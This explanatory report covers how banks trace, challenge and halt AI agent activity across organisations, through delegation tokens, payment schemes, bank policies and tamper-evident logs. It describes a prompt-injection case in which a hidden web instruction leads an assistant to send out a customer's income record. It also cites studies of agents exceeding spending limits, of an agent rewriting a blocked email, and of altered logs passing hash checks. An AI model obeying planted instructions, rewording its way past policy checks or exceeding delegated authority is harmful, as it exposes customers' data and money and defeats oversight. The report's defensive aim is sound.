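# Tracing, challenging and halting automated activity that crosses organisations in regulated industries

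## How automated activity comes to cross several organisations

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public bodies have long relied on outside companies for parts of their work. A lender buys credit reports, an insurer hires loss adjusters, and almost all of these organisations rent computing power. In the last few years they have also begun to buy software agents. An *agent* is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, and most agents now run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A task that an agent handles for a bank may pass through half a dozen companies in a few seconds, quite possibly with no employee watching at any of them.

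An *institution* is the regulated firm or public body that answers to a supervisor for the activity. A *provider* is an outside organisation that supplies the institution with a model, an agent, data or a service. The *chain* is the sequence of people, agents and organisations through which an activity passes. A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. For example, a bank is the principal of its lending agent, and a customer is the principal of their AI assistant. The institution has to answer for the results of the whole chain, although it controls only part of it.

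### Agents and fixed processes

Finance has long used automation, and most of it involves no agents. In a fixed process, a programmer writes the steps in advance. For a small loan, the program might check the applicant's identity, fetch a credit score, compare it with a cut-off, then pay out the loan or refuse it.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system in which a language model works in a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step and returns the result, and the model plans again. A system that uses a language model without this loop is not an agent under that definition.

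When an agent handles a loan application, the same application can take many routes. If the credit file is thin, the agent may order a second report, ask for payslips or offer a smaller sum, and nobody specified in advance which it would do. Two applicants with nearly identical files may get different treatment. An investigator can usually work out what a fixed process did from its code and inputs, but can trace an agent's route only if someone recorded it at the time.

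Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), notes that sellers now attach the label "agentic" to older rules-based workflows with little real autonomy. Mills sorts systems by what is left for the human to do. From most to least involved, the person operates the AI as a tool, works with it as a collaborator, gives it guidance as a consultant, approves the actions it prepares, or only observes while it acts within limits set beforehand. Tracing and stopping are hardest when the person only observes, because no human made the individual decision and there is nobody to ask about it.

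### How many financial firms use agents

For the United Kingdom the main source is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey it has run with the FCA. 196 firms responded, 86% of which use AI, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The legal directory Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the figures on agents cover only the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% of which had deployed agents. Just 2%, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

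Surveys elsewhere produce very different numbers. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) drew on 203 fintechs and 149 traditional financial institutions around the world. It found that 52% were adopting agentic AI, with 29% running pilots and 23% at a more mature stage. *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) reports that only 13% of financial institutions in Hong Kong had implemented agentic AI and another 56% planned to, based on a survey and interviews between January and July 2026.

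The figures probably differ partly because the surveys define adoption differently. The Hong Kong figure excludes firms that only plan to use agents, so Cambridge's 23% is a fairer comparison than its 52%. Firms also report their own use, and the industry uses the word "agent" loosely, so some firms in the UK's 80% may be counting chatbots or scripted workflows. The low figure for autonomy seems safer to rely on, since firms have little reason to understate it. All three surveys cover finance, and none measures adoption in health care.

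Firms have gone further in relying on outside suppliers than in giving AI autonomy. According to Lewis Silkin, third parties supply 39% of the AI systems in the UK survey and 53% of those that firms rate as highly material. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), in which the Chinese news service 凤凰网财经 relays the *Financial Times*, adds that only 24% of firms claim a deep understanding of these third-party systems, while 81% rely mainly on the supplier's assurances. A firm in that position will struggle to reconstruct a decision that went wrong inside a supplier's product.

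### A loan that passes through six companies

In a hypothetical case, a bank offers small instalment loans using a lending agent from a software vendor. The agent runs on a language model that another company hosts. A customer asks an AI assistant to find a loan, and the assistant sends an application to the bank. The lending agent buys a score from a credit bureau, decides to lend, and instructs a payment firm to pay out. The agent orders 40 payouts a minute, averaging £250 each, so £10,000 leaves the bank every minute and £600,000 every hour.

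Most firms do not do this yet. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, reports in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that banks remain cautious about AI in core financial decisions, partly because they worry about explaining the results. But the components already exist. The Board also describes banks that use third-party credit-scoring models, some of them on external cloud systems. The FCA said in October that agents can already search across products, manage payments and transact with other agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

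Each party to the loan has a different view of it:

| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, and the company behind the assistant | The customer's request, the messages to and from the bank, the money arriving | Whether to apply, what to disclose, whether to repay early |
| Bank | The application, the score, the decision, the payment instruction, the loan account | Lending policy, spending limits, the agent's access to the bank's systems, the loan contract |
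| Agent vendor | The agent's instructions, software versions, tool use and errors | The agent's software and its updates; suspension of the service |
| Model host | The text entering and leaving the model, and the model version in use | The model, its updates, the vendor's account |
| Credit bureau | The enquiry, the applicant's file, the scoring method | The file, corrections to it, the score |
| Payment firm | Payee, amount, time, and the bank's instruction | Whether and when to send the money; requests to return it |

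No single organisation sees the whole loan. The bank sees the most, but it cannot see what the customer told the assistant, how the bureau weighed a missed phone bill, or what changed in the latest software update unless the vendor tells it. The model host has the text of every exchange but may not know which ones ended in a loan. The payment firm knows the least about why the money is moving, although it is the last company that can stop the transfer.

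There is no agreement on who should answer for the result. Mills holds that firms stay responsible for their services when they use third-party models. But in a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, only 38% of regulators, 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors put primary responsibility on the regulated institution. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide responsibility case by case.

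### Three settings, and how control shrinks

Reid and colleagues classify agent systems into three settings, based on the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents dealing with each other.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation sets every agent's goals and permissions, runs or chooses the systems the agents work on, and can change or stop any agent on its own authority. Problems still occur, for instance when one agent accepts another's error as fact and passes it on, but the organisation can remedy them itself.

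Under *federated governance*, several organisations run agents in a shared environment and accept common rules, which they either negotiate among themselves or take from a platform. Each organisation governs only its own agents. Reid and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this arrangement. First, each organisation's records and monitoring stop at its own boundary by default and are not linked to those of the others. Second, once an agent has made a commitment or sent data across that boundary, its owner cannot undo this alone. The owner then needs the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute or a court, all of which are slow compared with an agent that makes 40 payments a minute.

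In an *open environment* there is no common authority. An organisation may not know whom the other agent works for, or whether it is dealing with an agent at all. Reid and colleagues advise treating every such counterparty as potentially hostile. The organisation can tightly restrict its own agent to a few tools and a narrow task, or it can join voluntary schemes for identifying and vetting agents. Reid and colleagues describe these schemes as largely immature. For a bank, restricting the agent looks like the realistic choice. The lending agent might accept applications only as a form with set fields, and ignore any instruction that the customer's assistant inserts in the text.

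The example does not fit neatly into one setting. Reid and colleagues treat an organisation and the vendor that runs its agent as joint deployers of a single agent, which would put the bank, the agent vendor and the model host together under singular governance. That describes authority reasonably well, since the bank decides whether the agent runs at all. But it overstates how unified the arrangement is in practice, because each company holds its own records and the bank may need the other two to respond to its requests.

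The bureau and the payment firm are closer to the federated case. They may run ordinary software with no agent in it, but contracts bind them to the bank and the same boundaries apply. The customer's assistant could be federated or open. The exchange is federated if the customer has logged in and can be relied on to keep to the bank's terms, and open if an unknown assistant arrives through the public website. A bank that built its application page for humans may have moved into the open setting without noticing, because its customers started sending software.

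### Tracing, challenging, halting and reversing

When something goes wrong in a chain like this, the institution needs to be able to do four separate things. *Tracing* means joining the records of the different organisations to establish what happened. A *challenge* is a formal objection that obliges someone to review a decision. A *halt* stops some or all of an agent's further actions. *Reversal* undoes a completed action or compensates for it. An institution with good records or an emergency stop control may still be unable to do most of these things.

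Suppose the vendor updates the lending agent at 10:00, and from then on the agent misreads the bureau's code for "no credit file found" as "no problems found". One approved applicant in ten has no file. By the time a member of the bank's staff spots the pattern at 10:25, the agent has approved 1,000 loans worth £250,000, and about 100 of them are unsound.

The bank halts the agent at once by blocking its access, which stops £10,000 of new loans a minute. But suppose the payment firm holds each instruction for three minutes before it releases the money. Its queue still contains 120 payouts worth £30,000, which the payment firm has to stop itself. About 12 of them are unsound, but the bank can't easily tell the firm which ones. Until someone traces them, the choice is to delay 108 sound borrowers or let the bad loans through.

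A trace would combine the three organisations' records to explain the fault and identify the 100 loans. The bank's records show which applicants it paid, the bureau's show what the code meant, and the vendor's show that the agent's behaviour changed at 10:00. The trace would not recover any money, and if the bank had traced before halting, another 40 payouts would have gone out for every minute the trace took.

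Challenges would do little to expose this fault, because the people it affects got the loans they asked for and have little reason to complain. The people who object are those the agent refused. For example, a woman whose application failed at 10:10 because the bureau confused her file with a namesake's has a good case. A review could correct the decision, but it would not give the bank any information about the 100 unsound loans. The reviewer would also need a trace of her application to find the bureau's mistake. Without one, the bank could give her a form to fill in but not a proper answer.

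By 10:25, 880 payouts had already gone through, about 88 of them unsound. The customers have the money in their accounts or have spent it, and each has a loan agreement with the bank. The bank can ask for early repayment, waive interest or write off the debt, but it cannot simply reverse the transaction.

Reducing an agent's authority before it closes a deal may not stop it from exceeding the new limit. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

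## Identifying an agent and the authority it acts under

When the AI assistant in the lending example sends its application, the bank needs to know whose software it is and what the customer has allowed it to do. The way the assistant gained access largely determines how much of this the bank can establish, either at the time or months later.

### An agent with the customer's password

The easiest way to let an agent into a bank account is to hand over the username and password. The agent logs in to the bank's website in a browser and clicks through the pages as the customer would. If the bank texts the customer a one-time code, the customer can pass that on too. The bank's server accepts the credentials because they are correct. As the law firm Hunton points out in a legal update for banks, the agent then has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail.

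Suppose £900 leaves the account and the customer complains. The bank's log contains a username, a correct password and a payee. The customer may have made the payment and forgotten it. The assistant may have made it, on instruction or by mistake. A thief may have made it with a password stolen from the company behind the assistant. The log entry could be the same in every case. To find out which happened, an investigator needs the customer's description of what they asked for and the records of the company behind the assistant, but the bank probably has no contract that entitles it to those records.

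Proof that an agent made a payment would not establish whether the payment was authorised. In Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, a banking source cautions that such activity is not automatically unauthorised if the customer shared the login voluntarily. The obvious way for the bank to stop the agent is to disable the password, but that also locks out the customer.

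Banks can still guess from behaviour whether an agent is running a session. Plaid, a company that connects bank accounts to apps, sells a tool that analyses thousands of signals from the device, the network and behaviour during the session. According to The Paypers' *Plaid launches Agent Detection for AI agents*, the tool flags agent sessions and identifies the AI company behind them. Plaid claims that the tool found 2.3 times as many agent sessions as competing products, with no more false alarms. However, Plaid ran the test itself, and the ratio does not show how many agents all the products missed. A good detector could justify blocking a session, but an investigator would still not know what the customer had asked the agent to do.

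Banks solved a similar problem for human helpers long ago. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) requires anyone a customer appoints to help with an account to have their own username and password. The customer can limit some helpers to viewing the account and let others make transactions. The customer is responsible for what a helper does, including transactions the customer did not want, but the bank can tell who logged in and can remove the helper without affecting the customer's own access.

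### Delegated access, step by step

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program, such as an agent, use a customer's account at another company without the password. The customer grants a *scope*, which is a list of permitted actions. An *authorisation server* checks the customer's identity and issues a *token*, a short message that the agent presents as proof of permission. The server can sign the token digitally so that a receiver can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it.

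In the lending example, the process could go like this:

1. The assistant sends the customer to the bank's own login page. The customer logs in there and approves two things: reading their income records and submitting a loan application. The assistant never sees the password.
2. The bank's authorisation server records the approval and issues a token.
3. The assistant attaches the token to the loan application.
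4. The bank's loan service checks the signature, the expiry time and the scope. It stores the token's details with the application and passes it to the lending agent.

To make the agent visible, the token has to identify it separately from the customer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693, provides a way to do this. The assistant sends the authorisation server one token that represents the customer and another that represents the assistant. The server returns a single token that covers both:

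```
{
  "iss": "bank-authorisation-server",
  "aud": "bank",
  "jti": "token-7731",
  "exp": 1791368100,
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "scope": "income:read loan:apply",
  "act": { "sub": "shopping-assistant" }
}
```

The `sub` field, short for subject, identifies the customer whose authority the assistant is using. The `act` field identifies the actor, here the assistant. The other fields give the issuer, the intended receiver, a serial number, and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:15 UTC on 7 October 2026. If the customer disputes the loan next year, the bank can look up token-7731 and see that an assistant applied with permission.

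RFC 8693 also allows the server to issue a token with no `act` field, which it calls impersonation. The agent then becomes indistinguishable from the customer again, so a bank that adopts token exchange still has to configure its server to require delegation.

The token also does not contain the customer's actual instruction. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, observes that clicking a button gives a clear and auditable record of intent, whereas an agent may have to interpret a voice message, a scanned invoice or a long email thread. The customer may have told the assistant to "see what I could borrow" and then found that it had applied, but the token would still look valid to the bank.

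South considers OAuth adequate for agents that work within a single organisation's systems while the user is present. It may fall short when agents cross between organisations, run unattended for a long time or serve several people at once. In the lending example, the process crosses between organisations when the lending agent requests a report from the credit bureau. The bureau has no reason to recognise a token from the bank's authorisation server, so the agent orders the report through the bank's own account. This is legitimate because the agent works for the bank, not the customer. But the bureau's log will then contain the bank's name and nothing about the assistant that started the process.

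### Delegation to a second agent

Suppose the assistant passes the income check to a document agent from another company. The document agent sends the bank's authorisation server the assistant's token together with one that represents itself. It receives a new token, shown here without the fields that work as before:

```
{
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "scope": "income:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "document-agent",
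    "act": { "sub": "shopping-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the agent now acting, and the inner one identifies the agent that delegated the work to it. The scope has narrowed, so the document agent can read income records but cannot apply for a loan. A third agent would add another nested `act`, and an investigator could read the whole chain of delegation from a single token.

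Under RFC 8693, however, a token lists earlier actors for information only. The receiver must decide on access from the token's main fields and the current actor. If the bank trusts the document agent but not the assistant that delegated work to it, the bank therefore needs to refuse the exchange that would issue the second token.

Authority should narrow at every handover, but RFC 8693 leaves the new token's scope to the server's policy, so a badly configured server could issue a token with broader scope than the one it received. South calls chains of agents an open problem because they lack clear mechanisms for reducing scope at each step.

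An agent's authority can also widen when its token does not reach the final system. Many agents connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular standard for such connections. The agent proves its identity to an MCP server, which then logs in to the final system separately. South notes that MCP has not fully standardised this second login, so companies often build their own. If a company's server uses one powerful account for every request, an agent with read-only permission may gain write access. The final system then logs every request under the server's name.

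An agent with narrow permissions can still collect a lot of information over time. If it is allowed to read one day's balance, it can assemble a year's financial history by asking every day, without exceeding its scope. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on agent permissions and identifies limiting this kind of aggregation as one of the main unresolved problems.

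A permission can also go out of date before its token expires. If the customer changes their mind at 10:05, a loan service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will still accept it until 10:15. Shorter-lived tokens reduce the problem, and an institution can cancel a token early if its systems support that. But some tasks outlast any short token, so the agent has to keep renewing it, and renewals can keep an old permission in force long after the customer has forgotten about it.

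### An agent induced to act for someone else

An agent can hold a valid token and stay within the token's scope, yet use that authority on behalf of someone who has none. Computer scientists call this the *confused deputy* problem.

Attackers usually hijack language-model agents through *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, the assistant might visit a loan comparison site that contains a hidden instruction for visiting agents to submit the user's income record for a "pre-check". The assistant has permission to read the record, so it fetches it from the bank and sends it to the site. The bank's log shows the right customer, the right agent and a permitted request, with no sign of the attack. The bank's own lending agent is an even more attractive target because it can order payouts.

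Surapani and colleagues argue that institutions should treat prompt injection as a failure of authorisation as well as a weakness in the model. They propose that each time an agent tries to use a tool, a check should consider both who passed authority to whom and where the content that prompted the action came from. An order to send out an income record would fail this check if it came from a web page but pass if it came from the customer.

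It is much less clear whether this works in practice. A language model takes in the customer's request and the web page as one body of text, so it may be hard to establish which part led to the action. Surapani and colleagues list enforcement at the moment of use among the unresolved gaps. They found few documented deployments in which every consequential action was reliably traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards.

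### Which software, which run, which company

The tokens above identify the assistant only as "shopping-assistant". This shows that an agent was involved, but not which one, since millions of people may use the same product. An identifier can refer to a type of agent, one running instance of it, or the organisation responsible for it, and an investigator needs each for a different purpose.

| Identifier | Example | Questions it answers | What it leaves open |
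|---|---|---|---|
| Agent type | Lending agent, version 5.2 | Which software acted? Which other decisions might share its fault? | Which run took this action |
| Running instance | Run 88134, started at 10:08 | Which actions belong together? Which run should the institution stop? | Who built the agent or answers for it |
| Responsible organisation | The vendor's registered name | Whom can the institution contact or hold to a contract? | What the software did, and why |

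With the faulty update in the lending example, the vendor's name would appear on every loan since the service began, and the version number would narrow the search to the 1,000 loans after 10:00. To find the 100 unsound loans, the bank also needs the bureau's code for each applicant. None of the three identifiers shows whom the agent was acting for, so that information has to come from the token.

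An identifier is also only as reliable as the check behind it. MCP has used dynamic client registration, which lets any program register itself with a server and receive credentials. South calls this a critical security flaw because it produces a large number of anonymous clients. A bank could give each client a different number and still not know which company to contact.

JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its website require an AI agent to identify itself as one at all times, label its traffic, and answer truthfully if asked whether it is human. These rules rely on honesty, and a criminal's agent has no reason to comply. Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are working on a more structured protocol, nicknamed "Poppy". Sierra says it will cover how a personal agent identifies itself, obtains the customer's permission and deals with a company (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue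 agents’*). South warns that if every AI company develops its own system, institutions will have to build a separate integration for each and defend against different weaknesses in each.

### Payment credentials for agents

A token from the customer's bank is of little use in a shop. If the customer borrowed the money for a washing machine and the assistant buys it, the shop takes a card number, and the card network asks the card's issuer to approve the payment. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that the issuer may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

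Payment companies have introduced several schemes that address different parts of this problem. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with an "agentic token", an extension of the substitute numbers that already protect cards stored on phones. A registered agent pays with this token, so its purchases can be recognised as an agent's.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which followed in October 2025, is designed mainly for the shop. An approved agent signs its requests to the shop's website with a private key, and the shop checks the signature against the matching public key. The signature works only for that site and for a short time, so a thief who copies it cannot reuse it elsewhere. The shop can then let the agent in while blocking other automated visitors.

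Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025 with Mastercard and American Express among its partners, adds a record of what the customer agreed to. In its original version, a customer who is present signs a "mandate" for the actual basket and price, while one who will be absent signs conditions in advance, such as a washing machine for no more than £400. A separate payment mandate shows the network and the card issuer that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

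The signed mandate is probably the most useful of these to an investigator because it survives as evidence of the customer's limits. If the assistant spends £450, it has exceeded them, but if it buys a reconditioned machine for £380 when the customer wanted a new one, the mandate may not help. Who bears the loss then depends on the rules on disputed payments. All of these schemes work only if the agent, the shop and the issuer take part.

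### How American banks treated customers' agents in October 2026

Approved routes of this kind were still incomplete when consumer agents arrived in large numbers. Meta launched its Muse assistant in September 2026, and within weeks several of the largest US financial firms had to say whether customers could use such agents in their accounts.

JPMorgan Chase was the first to block outside AI agents. On 13 October its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that letting in any outside agent was too risky for clients and the bank. According to Hong, a spokesperson added that the bank refuses access when it detects an agent using a customer's credentials. Agents can still read some data, such as balances, through Plaid or another connector, but they cannot send money or pay bills. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) notes that the bank has given no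 date for allowing direct access. Hunton reports that from January 2027 the bank's terms will treat everything an agent does with access from a customer as authorised by that customer.

Three days later, Citi said that it did not let third-party agents log in to accounts or transact directly in its digital banking, although it too permits limited read-only access through certain providers. On the same day, Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the broker was blocking unauthorised agents 10 to 20 times a week, according to Hunton. That figure covers only the agents Schwab caught. Wurster was concerned that neither the firm nor the customer can control what an outside agent does, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. A customer might ask for a review of their finances without expecting the agent to move any money. Schwab is developing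 MCP connections that would let agents look up balances and do research but not start transactions.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises terms effective from 24 November, under which the bank may treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from the customer. The bank may also block particular tools, but it did not announce a general ban. Under the full terms, customers use agents at their own risk, and the bank accepts no duty to monitor what agents do. Customers must also withdraw an agent's permission themselves and keep proof that they did so, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the changes. A spokesperson said customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank cannot always see when they do.

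A bank that issues an agent's token itself has its own record of the permission and can also record when the customer withdraws it. When permission bypasses the bank, the customer has to prove what happened. A consultant cited by Realtid asks what follows if the customer can prove they told the agent to stop but it carried on.

The security case for the restrictions is strong. A shared password exposes the whole account, and Hunton lists other dangers, including criminals' bots that pose as legitimate agents and fraudsters who manipulate an agent's payment instructions. There is less evidence of actual harm. Axios reported that some agents appeared to go beyond their users' instructions, but Gulf News found no confirmed report of a customer losing money in the activity that Axios and Reuters described.

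Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Hunton cites a warning from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that agents could move money from checking accounts that pay about 0.1% to alternatives that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A customer with $10,000 would earn at least $320 more a year. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan Chase is piloting Smart Cash, its own tool for moving customers' funds to earn a better return. Read-only access suits both motives, since an agent that cannot move money can neither steal deposits nor shift them to a competitor. It is therefore hard to tell from the restrictions alone which motive mattered more.

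Supporters of customer access mostly accept that agents should not hold passwords. The technology investor David Sacks, quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), argues that most of the reported activity was customers sharing their logins, not cyberattacks. He also argues that banks should support agents that work at a user's direction, and points to American Express, which has an authorised connection in Muse that users can grant, limit and revoke. He regards read-only access as a sensible interim step and thinks banks should be careful about full access with a customer's credentials.

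Theo Wasserberg of the fintech company Embat makes a similar case in ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026). Businesses have long let others operate their accounts under mandates, with set limits, dual approvals and a record of who authorised what, and he proposes a digital equivalent for agents. His company sells to this market, but the comparison is fair. Something similar already exists in Germany, where Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Hong reports that the assistants could place trades only with the user's approval and could not make payments or withdraw money.

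US law has not yet settled whether customers can insist on such access. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act that required banks to share account data with third parties a customer had authorised. A court blocked the rule's enforcement, and the bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. Hunton's list of unresolved questions includes who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for the access.

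## What each organisation records, and how records are protected from alteration

A token expires within minutes, and the agent's run has usually ended long before a customer complains. The bank then has to rely on what it and the other companies recorded at the time. A *log* is a time-ordered record of events that one organisation keeps. How useful it is to an investigator depends on which details each entry contains and whether anyone could have changed them since.

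### One entry from the lending agent

In the lending example, the faulty agent pays £250 at 10:08 to a customer who has no file at the credit bureau. A useful log entry for that payout might look like this:

```
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T10:08:41Z",
  "principal": "bank",
  "request": "token-7731",
  "agent": "lending-agent/5.2",
  "run": "88134",
  "model": "host-model/2026-09-14",
  "config": "sha256:5be1...c2",
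  "authority": "lending-mandate-12, up to 500 GBP",
  "input": "sha256:9d07...4a",
  "data_read": {"report": "cb-90417", "code": "NO_FILE"},
  "tool": "payment.create",
  "arguments": {"payee": "customer-4821", "amount": "250.00 GBP"},
  "result": "accepted as pay-66120",
  "approval": "none required under 500 GBP"
}
```

The principal is the bank, but the entry also includes the token that came with the application, because the customer's assistant started the process. Each field answers a question that someone may ask months later:

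| Field | Later question |
|---|---|
| Time | Did this happen before or after the 10:00 update? |
| Principal and request | Whom did the agent work for, and whose request set it off? |
| Agent and run | Which software acted, and what else did it do in the same run? |
| Model and configuration | Which other loans came from the same set-up? |
| Authority | Did the bank allow a payout of this size? |
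| Input | Is the application that the customer now shows us the one the agent received? |
| Data read | What did the bureau actually reply? |
| Tool and arguments | What did the agent order, for whom and for how much? |
| Result | Did the order take effect, and which payment should the bank try to recall? |
| Approval | Did a person agree to this payout, or did the rules not require it? |

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises compliance guidance that also calls for recording the sensitivity of the data and the outcome of any policy check. The guidance recommends writing each entry when the event happens, not when the task ends. That way, if the lending agent crashes just after ordering a payout, the bank still has a record of the order.

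An audit log can easily omit the details of an action. A draft standard on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force lists seven minimum audit fields. Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that these include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log could record the action as "payment ordered" and satisfy the draft, leaving an investigator to find out who received the money.

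For payouts that need a person's approval, the approval field in the entry should refer to an approval that a separate system stored, including the payee and the amount. In a case that Zhao and colleagues constructed for teaching, an agent emails a document to a press address after a user apparently clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The agent's log contains the click, but the authorisation server has no approval for sending that document to that recipient. The click shows only that the interface registered a confirmation under the user's account.

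### Actions, data access, messages and stated reasoning

The payout is an action, because it changes something outside the agent. Fetching the bureau's report is data access, which changes nothing but matters if the customer asks who looked at their file or an investigator asks what information the agent had. Messages are the text passed between the agent, its model and other agents. Stated reasoning is the model's written explanation of what it is doing and why.

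These records tend to end up with different companies. Messages to and from the model, including any stated reasoning, pass through the model host, but its settings and contracts determine whether it keeps them.

A model's stated reasoning is evidence of what the model wrote, not of what caused its decision. Suppose the lending agent wrote, "The bureau reports no problems, so I will approve." The loan looks sound until a reader compares that sentence with the bureau's code and sees the fault. A log should therefore keep the reasoning separate from the facts and label it as the model's own text.

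Readers don't reliably make this distinction themselves. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five coding agents on fourteen programming tasks, then had three language models examine the records, quote their evidence and say which of it rested on more than the agent's own words. All three overestimated the share that did, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

Keeping only final outputs saves space but removes most of what an investigator needs. Between 10:00 and 10:25, the lending agent's final outputs would be 1,000 approvals, with nothing to distinguish the 100 unsound ones. When Dai and colleagues gave the examiners only the finished code, the examiners could name the fault the agent had been working on in at most 17% of runs. With the full record, they named it in 74% to 91% of runs.

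Final outputs also don't show failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second try. Someone who sees only the sent email can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

### Chaining the entries together

The usual protection for a log starts with a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short value called a hash or fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint.

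In a *hash chain*, each fingerprint depends on the current entry and on the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the content of entry i, h(i) is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. A toy function shows how this works. Let H(h, r) be the remainder when 31h + 17r is divided by 997, and let the chain start from h(0) = 0. The log contains four payouts, and someone later changes the second from £400 to £100:

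| Entry | Original payout | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £250 | 262 | 262 |
| 2 | £400 | 964 | 849 |
| 3 | £150 | 530 | 953 |
| 4 | £300 | 593 | 745 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 849 for the second entry but finds 964 in the log, and so knows that something is wrong there. If the forger replaces 964 with 849, the third entry's fingerprint comes out as 953 instead of 530. The forger therefore has to replace every later fingerprint as well.

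A forger who can write to the whole log can quickly recompute every fingerprint from the altered entry onwards, even with SHA-256, and the chain will verify. The auditor can then catch the change only by comparing the last fingerprint with a copy stored elsewhere before the change, which is still 593.

Digital signatures, like those on access tokens, make it harder to alter records undetected. If the organisation signs each entry, a forger without its private key can recompute the fingerprints but can't sign the changed entries.

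*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) combines the two methods in a security system for agents that work across organisations. For every database read or write it allows, the system logs the agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments. The organisation where the action took place signs each entry, which includes the hash of the previous entry. The log does not yet record who delegated the task to whom, so an investigator would also need the delegation tokens.

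### What a valid chain can miss

Nguyen and Husain tested their own log by tampering with it. The check detected every change to an agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool or the arguments, as well as a forged signature. It did not detect the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. In the toy example, the first three entries still verify if someone removes the fourth. Nguyen and Husain also acknowledge that someone who stole the signing key could write an alternative history that passes every check.

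A chain cannot reveal events that were never entered in it. If the agent's software fails to log a payout, the remaining entries still link correctly. Nor can a chain detect false entries. If the vendor's software logs the lending agent's interpretation, "no problems found", instead of the bureau's code, the chain protects that mistake from correction.

Dai and colleagues tested this on aider, a coding agent. They changed its *harness*, the software that runs the model, calls the tools and writes the record. In 14 runs the harness left a reply from the model out of the record, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed the harness's own hash-chain check.

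Records can also be incomplete when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, it rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the records were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason, and nothing in them indicated a gap.

Reading records more carefully doesn't reliably reveal alterations. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and mixed the altered versions with the originals. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. A human panel flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

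Zhao and colleagues prove that no check of the log alone can close this gap. In the lending example, two different histories could produce the same log, with the same valid signatures. In one, every payout followed the bank's rules. In the other, the agent made one further payout that broke the rules, and its software left that payout out of the log. Someone who reads only the log therefore cannot establish that every payout followed the rules.

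### Outside copies and counterparty receipts

A bank can guard against entries being cut from the end of its log, and against forgery with stolen keys, by regularly sending the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. Some systems publish the fingerprint on a blockchain instead. If the bank sends these details every minute, a forger can secretly remove or rewrite only the entries added since the last update. In the lending example, payouts average about £10,000 a minute.

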